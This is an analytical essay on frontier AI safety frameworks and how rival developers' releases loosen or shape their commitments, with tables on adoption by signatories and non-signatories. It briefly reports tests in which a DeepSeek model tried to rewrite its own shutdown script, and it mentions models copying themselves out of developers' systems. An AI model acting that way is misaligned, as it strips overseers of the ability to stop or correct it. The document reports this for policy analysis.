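The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, while a Critical model creates new routes to it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI requires safeguards before deploying a High model and while developing a Critical one.

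The clause on rivals applies if another frontier developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it:

- judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

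OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement published with it, lists the clause among the changes in the new version.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would constrain it a good deal if the rival were Google, but much less if the rival publishes its weights, because almost any filter on a hosted service is better than safeguards that users can remove. If DeepSeek or Moonshot triggered the clause, the main restraint on OpenAI would be its own judgment of the overall risk.

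In biology and chemistry at least, OpenAI's High threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release would not change the model's classification. Under DeepSeek's system, by contrast, a model's tier can fall when rivals improve.

Rivals can also affect the outcome less visibly. When OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments and any public evidence of those companies' safeguards. The framework doesn't require an announcement at this step. A rival's release could therefore tip a close decision without OpenAI invoking the clause.

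OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to address the Californian and European laws, still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI has since reworded the clause.

### Anthropic's conditional promises

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, interprets the policy's original version as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

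Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of other developers from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that total risk depends on many developers, and that if one paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

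The policy attaches conditions to the argument from added risk. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it thinks that the industry's overall risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, the report must:

- compare its capabilities and protections with those of competitors;
- explain how the comparison affected the decision;
- set out the benefits of continuing;
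- describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

A table in an appendix sets out when Anthropic would still delay. Its first two rows cover "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

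| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that Anthropic leads and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
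| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither promise to delay applies if a rival close behind can't show that its model is safe. One such rival is enough, because the promise in the second row requires evidence about all close rivals. Even if a rival tests thoroughly, Anthropic lacks that evidence if the rival publishes nothing. A non-signatory that reached this level with today's disclosure practices would therefore release Anthropic from the promise.

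Later editions have kept this structure. Version 3.1, in April, made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.2, later that month, let the trust request an outside review of Risk Reports. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in July, keeps the rules on marginal risk and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover, which is a much weaker promise than the one in version 2.2.

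### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's wording has become firmer. An earlier edition of its framework warned that Google's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* omit that warning from the same passage, but still say that some mitigations protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. When Google DeepMind (2025) updated the framework in February 2025, it argued for common industry standards because security is a "collective-action problem".

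Meta's definition of danger depends on what other models can already do. According to the excerpts METR collected in December 2025, Meta bases its thresholds on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. It promises to stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't mitigate the risk. But a model that offers no more than one already available for download arguably doesn't uniquely enable anything, so it might never reach the threshold. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the excerpt doesn't commit Meta to announcing that judgment publicly. The wording also suited Meta's open-weight business, regardless of what Chinese developers were doing.

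### Open-weight models in the EU code

Europe's code of practice has turned the same reasoning into a formal rule. Its signatories promise to protect their models against theft and unauthorised release, but the code exempts from this duty any model less capable than at least one model the public can download. DeepSeek uses the same threshold to separate L1 from L2.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for a hypothetical developer and based mainly on the code, shows how a company might adopt the rule. METR's summary limits the security requirement to models "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model". Read literally, this covers almost every model, since nearly any model is at least as good as some weak open one. But the code itself exempts a model if even one open model is better, and companies that signed the code have to follow it.

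The exemption makes sense for theft, because nobody needs to steal a model if a better one is free. It is harder to defend when a model copies itself out of its developer's computers, which METR's sample also treats as a security problem. The availability of a better model doesn't make that escape any safer.

If general ability is the right measure, the flagship models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are probably still covered, since they score above the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Smaller and older models may not be. Each stronger release by Moonshot or another open-weight developer can exempt a few more from the rule, without any company deciding to lower its standards. This is the most direct way non-signatories reduce other developers' obligations, though only for companies that follow the code. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission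 could enforce the law behind the code from August 2026.

METR's sample is stricter about which models may serve as a reference for lighter risk assessment. A reference model released after 10 July 2025 must have completed a full assessment under the code, with acceptable results, so a rival's untested release wouldn't qualify. The developer must also know enough about how the reference model works and have no reason to think it poses unacceptable risks.

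The sample also shows how comparing a model with its rivals can make a policy stricter. Its developer presumes that a model is dangerous in biology or chemistry if it scores about as well as Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent or Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and doesn't publish the weights of such a model. The makers of all three had taken precautions against that risk. In the November 2025 revision, METR cautioned that the sample doesn't represent METR's recommendations in the absence of regulation.

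### Whom the companies had in mind

The clauses do not name rivals. OpenAI refers to "another frontier AI model developer" and Anthropic to "competitors". OpenAI's footnotes credit Anthropic and Meta by name when it borrows from them, so it may have left names out of the clause to be tactful, or because it had no particular company in mind.

Chinese developers could have had some influence on OpenAI, which added the clause three months after DeepSeek released R1. The same document mentions "a world of continual frontier AI proliferation", but as a reason for developers to contribute more to advanced protections.

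Anthropic's argument applies more to signatories than to companies that never signed. To overtake a company that pauses, a rival has to be near the frontier already, and the closest are OpenAI and Google. The strongest non-signatories are months behind, so they would catch up during a long pause but might not during a short one. A signatory with a poor framework, such as xAI, would worry Anthropic as much as a company with none. If Anthropic's concern was mainly about other signatories, the Seoul commitments didn't give signatories enough confidence in one another.

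Rivals may not have been the only reason for the change. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of the old policy's thresholds for automated AI research. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals, so the old rules were becoming more demanding just as Anthropic replaced them. Anthropic gives another reason in the new policy, that fixed lists of controls had proved "overly rigid".

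No company is known to have used one of these clauses. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared hadn't arisen, and OpenAI's text describes only what it could do. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that rivals have had no effect, because OpenAI's advisory group can weigh rivals' deployments without announcing it. Anthropic's change also mattered as soon as it took effect, since the company no longer had to pause in circumstances where the old policy would have required it.

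### The defence and the reply

The companies argue in their defence that a promise protects nobody if no other developer keeps it. Anthropic adds that it will say openly when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. OpenAI presents its promise to stay more protective than the rival as a way to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Part of the critics' reply is that the companies are changing the terms of their commitments. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, readers disputed whether such commitments had ever implied that a company would pause even if others did not. One reader conceded that an earlier article on the commitments had discussed escape clauses and relied more on government policy than on voluntary action, but still found it odd to interpret "we will delay" as "we will delay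 unless others don't". The article gives the defenders some support, but Anthropic itself says that its previous policy applied "without regard to" what other developers did.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the same forum, makes the more basic objection that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" to begin with. It argues that the framework gives few details about the tests OpenAI will use and that the response to Critical capabilities has yet to be worked out. If that is right, the policy was already fairly loose before the clause on rivals loosened it further.

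Each company also decides whether a rival is dangerous enough to justify an exception, and it has a commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic's rules guard against this somewhat better than OpenAI's, because the board and the trust must approve a decision that rests heavily on competitors' actions. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement but no outside approval.

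## How far does imitation among competitors reach?

OpenAI and Anthropic can now relax their protections in response to what rivals do. It is harder to find cases where one company's framework led a competitor to write its own, though such influence probably explains the first few frameworks, from 2023 and early 2024. Among the developers that never signed the Seoul commitments, only DeepSeek has published anything close to a framework, and most of its policy resembles regulations and a Chinese template more than any rival's framework.

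### What each cause predicts

If companies adopt safety frameworks because their peers do, every close competitor of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google should eventually publish one, whether or not it signed the Seoul commitments. These companies compete for the same customers and researchers, so a company without a framework is at a disadvantage once enough rivals have one. Adoption should spread gradually, and new frameworks should resemble earlier ones.

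Government brokering should affect only the companies that made the promise. Their frameworks should appear around the deadline, and adoption should slow once governments stop asking. Legal compulsion should affect any company covered by a law that requires a framework, from the date the requirement takes effect.

| Cause | Who should adopt | When | What the text should resemble |
|---|---|---|---|
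| Peer emulation | Close competitors, signed or not | Gradually, after rivals publish | Rivals' frameworks |
| Government brokering | Signatories | Near a summit or deadline | The terms of the promise |
| Legal compulsion | Companies within the law's reach, signed or not | As duties begin | The law or its official guidance |

Imitation and the Seoul commitments overlap as causes. The commitments asked companies for the kind of document that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already written, so the governments may have been spreading a practice that began with imitation.

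### Who published, and when

The next table covers all twenty signatories and fifteen developers that never signed: DeepSeek, its eight Chinese competitors and the six developers outside China. It counts the twelve frameworks on METR's list plus DeepSeek's policy. It omits the Shanghai AI Laboratory because the lab's framework is a template for other developers, and InclusionAI for lack of information.

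| Group | Companies | With a framework | Rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, outside China | 17 | 12 | 71% | September 2023 to early 2025 |
| Signed, Chinese | 3 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Never signed, outside China | 6 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Never signed, Chinese | 9 | 1 | 11% | December 2026 |

Overall, 60% of signatories have published a framework, compared with 7% of non-signatories. The rate is 52% for companies outside China and 8% for Chinese companies. Neither signing nor being outside China is enough on its own. Outside China, signatories are more likely than non-signatories to have published a framework, but the only Chinese company that has published one didn't sign. Companies outside China are more likely than Chinese companies to have published one only if they signed.

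The 11% counts DeepSeek's policy as a framework, which is generous because the policy includes no public reporting and reportedly disappeared from the company's website within a day. Without it, no developer that stayed outside the commitments has a framework. Magic is counted as a signatory, although it published its framework seven months before it signed. Counting it as a non-signatory changes the overall rates to 58% and 13%, which makes little difference.

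The dates support brokering more clearly than the totals do. Seven of the twelve frameworks appeared around the Paris deadline, and then adoption stopped for at least eighteen months. If competitors were copying each other, others should have adopted frameworks during that time, when frameworks were better known than ever.

European duties began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, so legal compulsion also produced poor results over the same eighteen months. The laws seem to have changed the contents of existing frameworks instead. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published and updated fuller versions of their existing frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached.

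There is little evidence yet on whether a law can make a company publish its first framework, because few companies without a public framework clearly have a duty to publish one. Mistral, a French signatory, still had no published framework in the institute's July 2026 assessment. It may have an unpublished one, which the European code allows.

### Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI

All three Chinese signatories promised a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, and none is known to have published one by early December 2026.

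Zhipu has the longest record, having signed on the first day, in May 2024, nearly nine months before the deadline. In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. The one contrary entry is in the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 safety index, which lists Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. But METR left Zhipu off its December 2025 list, and the institute reported in July 2026 that the company had no published framework. The earlier entry probably came from Zhipu's own survey answers, as some other companies' entries did.

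Zhipu did change how it released models. In August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 alongside a programme called Shield of Open Source, which offers open-source developers free security audits, automated code-checking tools and free use of the model. Inc. Russia reported that the company limited the model's most sensitive offensive abilities to verified users and planned to hold back the weights for up to two weeks to strengthen its protections. According to the same article, this was the first time a Chinese developer had given safety as the reason for delaying a release. Three Zhipu employees also helped write the open-weight companion to the Shanghai framework.

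MiniMax and 01.AI signed only three days before the Paris summit opened. The deadline can't have meant much for companies that signed that late, but Nvidia signed on the same day and published its framework within weeks. The SemiAnalysis finding that major Chinese developers publish no full set of dangerous-capability tests also applies to MiniMax. Neither SemiAnalysis nor the Future of Life Institute covered 01.AI, and none of its models appear in the rankings used to establish who is near the frontier. The only evidence on 01.AI is that neither METR's list nor Zhu's collection includes a framework from it.

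So brokering failed with all three Chinese signatories. The British and South Korean governments made the request, and they have little influence over a company in Beijing or Shanghai. A domestic request may have worked better. In a comment on the article by Elmgren and colleagues, a reader objects that in July 2025, seven months after signing the Chinese commitments, DeepSeek and other major companies disclosed how they had carried them out. The reader links to a page on the website of CAICT, the state institute that announced the commitments.

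The same reader says that the "second round" of Chinese commitments, from which DeepSeek was missing, was only a work plan that no company had signed yet. If that is right, DeepSeek's absence means nothing. This is one person's account, but it is specific enough to take seriously. The comment also suggests that Chinese companies report on promises to their own authorities. But a report on the Chinese commitments would not be a framework, because those commitments contain no thresholds.

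### Self-selection and small numbers

Companies chose whether to sign, and those already inclined to publish a framework had the least to lose by promising one. A fairer test of whether the brokered commitments led companies to publish excludes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Magic, which published before they signed. Eight of the remaining sixteen signatories published a framework, which is 50%, or 62% of those outside China.

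Some of those eight would probably have published anyway. Self-selection can explain which companies published, but it explains less well why seven did so around the same summit. The governments' deadline almost certainly affected the timing, even if it had less effect on how many published.

Nationality is also a weaker explanation than it looks, because chance, though unlikely, could have produced the same pattern. If the twelve frameworks had been distributed at random among the twenty signatories, all three Chinese companies would have been left without one about 5% of the time. Among the sixteen signatories that remain after removing the early publishers, the figure is 10%.

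Business model and size may also explain some of the gap, because five of the eight signatories without a framework, including the three Chinese ones, are small developers of open-weight models.

The figures for non-signatories are even less reliable. Most of the six developers outside China have no model known to be near the frontier, so emulation doesn't clearly predict that they would have a framework yet. There is good evidence of frontier capability for only six non-signatories: Thinking Machines Lab, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. One of these six has published a framework, so a single new one from Moonshot would double the rate.

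### Where the parts of DeepSeek's policy came from

With so few adopters, the text of DeepSeek's policy may be better evidence of imitation than the number of adopters. Its parts seem to have come from several sources.

| Part of the policy | Closest earlier source | Evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| "Systemic risk", the four risk areas and the tiers | European law and its code of practice | Close resemblance |
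| Five red lines | Shanghai framework, version 2.0 | DeepSeek refers to it |
| Ethics committee | China's 2023 rules on ethics review | Matching name and minimum size |
| Reference models | Moonshot, the European code, or the companion to the Shanghai framework | Resemblance to all three |
| Tests without guardrails | DeepSeek's own R1 tests, or the companion | Resemblance to both |

DeepSeek wrote that people usually call these dangers systemic or frontier risks, according to IT之家. "Systemic risk" is the legal term in Europe, whereas American companies mostly speak of catastrophic or severe risk. DeepSeek's risk tiers also resemble those in the European code. In the extracts METR collected, the code's signatories must define "systemic risk tiers" by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, at least one must be a tier the model hasn't reached, and signatories may also consider a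 model's propensities. DeepSeek has three tiers based on capability, its models probably haven't reached the top one in most areas, and it tests for propensities.

DeepSeek's list of risks matches its rivals' frameworks less closely. METR names biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research as the most common dangers in company frameworks. Five of the twelve frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, list automated AI research or AI self-improvement as a separate risk, and Microsoft's includes it under advanced autonomy. DeepSeek doesn't list it, but does list harmful manipulation, which among the twelve appears only in Google DeepMind's framework and, under a slightly different name, in Nvidia's. A company copying Anthropic or OpenAI would more likely have listed automated AI research and left out manipulation.

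One of the four areas, loss of control, may come from the Chinese regulator. Preventing loss of control is one of the five principles in TC260's framework, which uses the same Chinese word for it as DeepSeek. But DeepSeek adopted none of TC260's scheme for sorting risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its use and those that follow for society. The news site Actualno calls the policy a direct consequence of TC260's framework and of models' growing ability to act on their own, but this is the site's interpretation, and it quotes nobody from DeepSeek in support.

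Resemblance is also weak evidence of imitation, because developers read the same research. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said in Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. Two companies could therefore arrive at nearly the same list of risks independently.

The red lines are the only part for which DeepSeek refers to its source, so there is little doubt about where they came from. The Shanghai laboratory had been applying its framework to DeepSeek's models since July 2025, when *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* covered eighteen models, including two of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek therefore had more than sixteen months to see how the method worked on its own products.

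Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework, also tested a DeepSeek model about a week before DeepSeek published its policy. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them. The 40% figure is close to the 39% that Fangcun AI found for V4.1 in October, though Fangcun compared different conditions.

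DeepSeek could hardly have set up a committee and written a policy in a week, when the summary alone runs to 12 pages, so most of the work must have been under way already. Concordia AI's result may have affected the publication date, or DeepSeek may have heard about the problem earlier.

DeepSeek's ethics committee matches China's 2023 rules on ethics review in both its Chinese name and its minimum of seven members. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are different kinds of body. Yicai Global describes DeepSeek's committee as newly established. DeepSeek may have needed one for regulatory reasons and also assigned it the new policy.

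DeepSeek could plausibly have taken the idea of reference models from a competitor. Its rule for L3 models resembles Moonshot's aim for hacking ability, but it covers four areas and is a condition rather than an aim. However, the European code and the companion to the Shanghai framework also compare a model with the best existing ones, so DeepSeek could have taken the idea from either of them instead. It could also have thought of it alone, since a company that trails the leaders has an obvious interest in comparing itself with them.

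DeepSeek probably learned to test without guardrails from its own tests of R1. It isn't reported to have adopted the companion's stricter tests of retrained models.

The best-documented influence on DeepSeek's policy is the template from Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory, followed by regulators in China and Europe. Among competitors, the evidence is strongest for Moonshot, a Chinese non-signatory, and no signatory's framework is the closest match for any part of the policy. This evidence concerns where DeepSeek found its material. DeepSeek may still have decided to write a policy because Anthropic and OpenAI had one.

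These sources also overlap. The Shanghai laboratory's researchers designed their yellow line to complement Anthropic's policy, so some of Anthropic's thinking may have reached DeepSeek second-hand. Companies also contributed to the second version of TC260's framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Elmgren and colleagues describe the spread of safety practice into China as "organic diffusion of best practices through locally grown institutions", which fits DeepSeek's red lines well. This is still imitation, but it passes through people who aren't competing for customers.

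### What the thirty months imply

DeepSeek published its policy thirty months after the Seoul summit, while the signatories that met the Paris deadline took about nine. Counting from the summit is slightly unfair to DeepSeek, which was not well known for frontier models until it released R1, but it still took more than 22 months from that release.

During that time DeepSeek could read twelve companies' frameworks for free. If its rivals' example had been reason enough to publish its own, DeepSeek could have done so in early 2025, when foreign criticism of R1's safety was loudest and seven signatories were publishing theirs at the same time. It published the R1 results that September and then went back to saying almost nothing.

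Several other things happened shortly before the policy appeared:

| Event | Time before DeepSeek's policy |
|---|---|
| Version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework | Four to five months |
| Version 3.0 of TC260's framework | 80 days |
| Draft Chinese export controls | 48 days |
| Moonshot's announcement on hacking ability | About six weeks |
| Tencent's announcement on hacking ability | 29 days |
| Concordia AI's shutdown test | About a week |

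Any of these could have prompted DeepSeek to act, and there are too many to tell from the timing which one did. Something specific to 2026 seems to have mattered, though, since DeepSeek could have followed the American companies' example years earlier. Its models had also become more capable, and a company may see no point in a policy about dangerous models until it expects to have one.

### The case for a race to the top

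The "race to the top" is the idea that a company that raises its safety standards puts pressure on rivals to match them. Its defenders can point out that the practice of publishing safety frameworks began this way, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publishing theirs before governments announced the Seoul commitments. Those commitments then turned the leaders' practice into a promise by sixteen companies. On this account, government brokering is not a rival explanation, because governments had something to broker only after competitors had created it.

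Imitation also doesn't have to be quick. A company several months behind the frontier has less to regulate and fewer staff to do it. DeepSeek's policy came when its models had begun to disable shutdown software in tests, and the policy is much stronger than some signatories' frameworks, such as those without capability thresholds.

Safety documents may also be the last thing to spread. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave partners such as Apple and Cisco restricted access to its strongest hacking model for defence. Four months later Zhipu had its own programme, including restricted access for verified users, and Inc. Russia described it as the Chinese industry's first answer to Glasswing. ByteDance set up a safety department with "Preparedness" in its name. Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba all reduced their models' offensive abilities within about a month of each other.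 None of this appears on METR's list, which covers only published policies, so an observer who looked only at documents in November 2026 would have missed these changes in China.

DeepSeek also published its policy while its American rivals were visibly cautious. 观察者网 noted that OpenAI had described its risk controls in November and disclosed a pause in internal training, and that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. The outlet's article presents DeepSeek's policy as part of the same movement.

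### The sceptic's reply

Zhipu's programme is evidence of competition but doubtful evidence of imitation. Zhipu presented it as an alternative to Anthropic's approach, arguing that if a few companies hold the most powerful weapons, everyone should have the best defences. *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reports that the founder, Tang Jie, had argued a month earlier that security comes from openness rather than barriers. The company also advertised that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a benchmark of finding software flaws, while admitting that it trailed Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of exploiting them. Free audits and a message about security are good marketing for a model like that. Zhipu also signed the Seoul commitments, so its programme can't show that imitation reaches non-signatories.

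The other Chinese announcements also have possible explanations besides imitation. The Ministry of Commerce published its draft export controls just before them, and the summer's accidents gave every developer a reason to worry about hacking. Companies responding to these events at the same time would look as if they were copying one another.

Thinking Machines Lab remains the hardest case to reconcile with a race to the top. It has close ties to OpenAI and faces none of the obstacles that Chinese developers do, but it had published no safety framework by September 2026.

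A sceptic can also accept that companies imitate each other but deny that this raises standards. The Future of Life Institute's July assessment found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing competitors. A developer that copies the leaders in 2026 therefore adopts looser promises than one that did so in 2024. DeepSeek's relative tiers may be an example, although their resemblance to OpenAI's and Anthropic's clauses on rivals could just as easily come from similar incentives.

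The two sides disagree partly about what counts. Sceptics who want binding public documents find one doubtful case among fifteen non-signatories, while people who accept filters, staged releases and new departments find five companies that changed something in 2026. The practices are real, and Moonshot's filter changed a model that anyone can download, which is more than some published frameworks have achieved. But a developer can easily drop a practice that no written rule requires when it makes its next model, and none has yet kept one up long enough to show that it will last.

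### Observations that would separate them

- **Whether DeepSeek restores its summary.** If it does so without a Chinese rule that requires it, and then publishes a tier for its next important model, the policy was more than a reaction to one bad week. If the summary stays down, DeepSeek has given its competitors very little to imitate.
- **Who publishes next, and when.** A framework from Moonshot, Alibaba or Tencent in the next year, before any law demands one, would be the best evidence yet for emulation among non-signatories. Several at once, just after a mandatory Chinese standard takes effect, would point to law.
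- **What happens to the export controls.** The draft isn't in force. If the ministry drops the restrictions on hacking tools and companies go on filtering their training data, fear of the rule can't be the main reason.
- **What Thinking Machines does.** It is probably too small for California's law to require a framework, so if it published one, the law would be an unlikely reason.
- **Which features spread.** Automated AI research is common in American frameworks and missing from DeepSeek's. If the next Chinese policies include it, or promise to stop training as well as release, their authors were probably reading American rivals. If they use the Shanghai framework's five red lines again, the template has more influence.
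- **Minutes and drafts.** A record of who proposed DeepSeek's policy, and which documents that person had in front of them, would settle more than any of the comparisons above. Companies rarely publish such records, but lawsuits and former employees sometimes bring them out.
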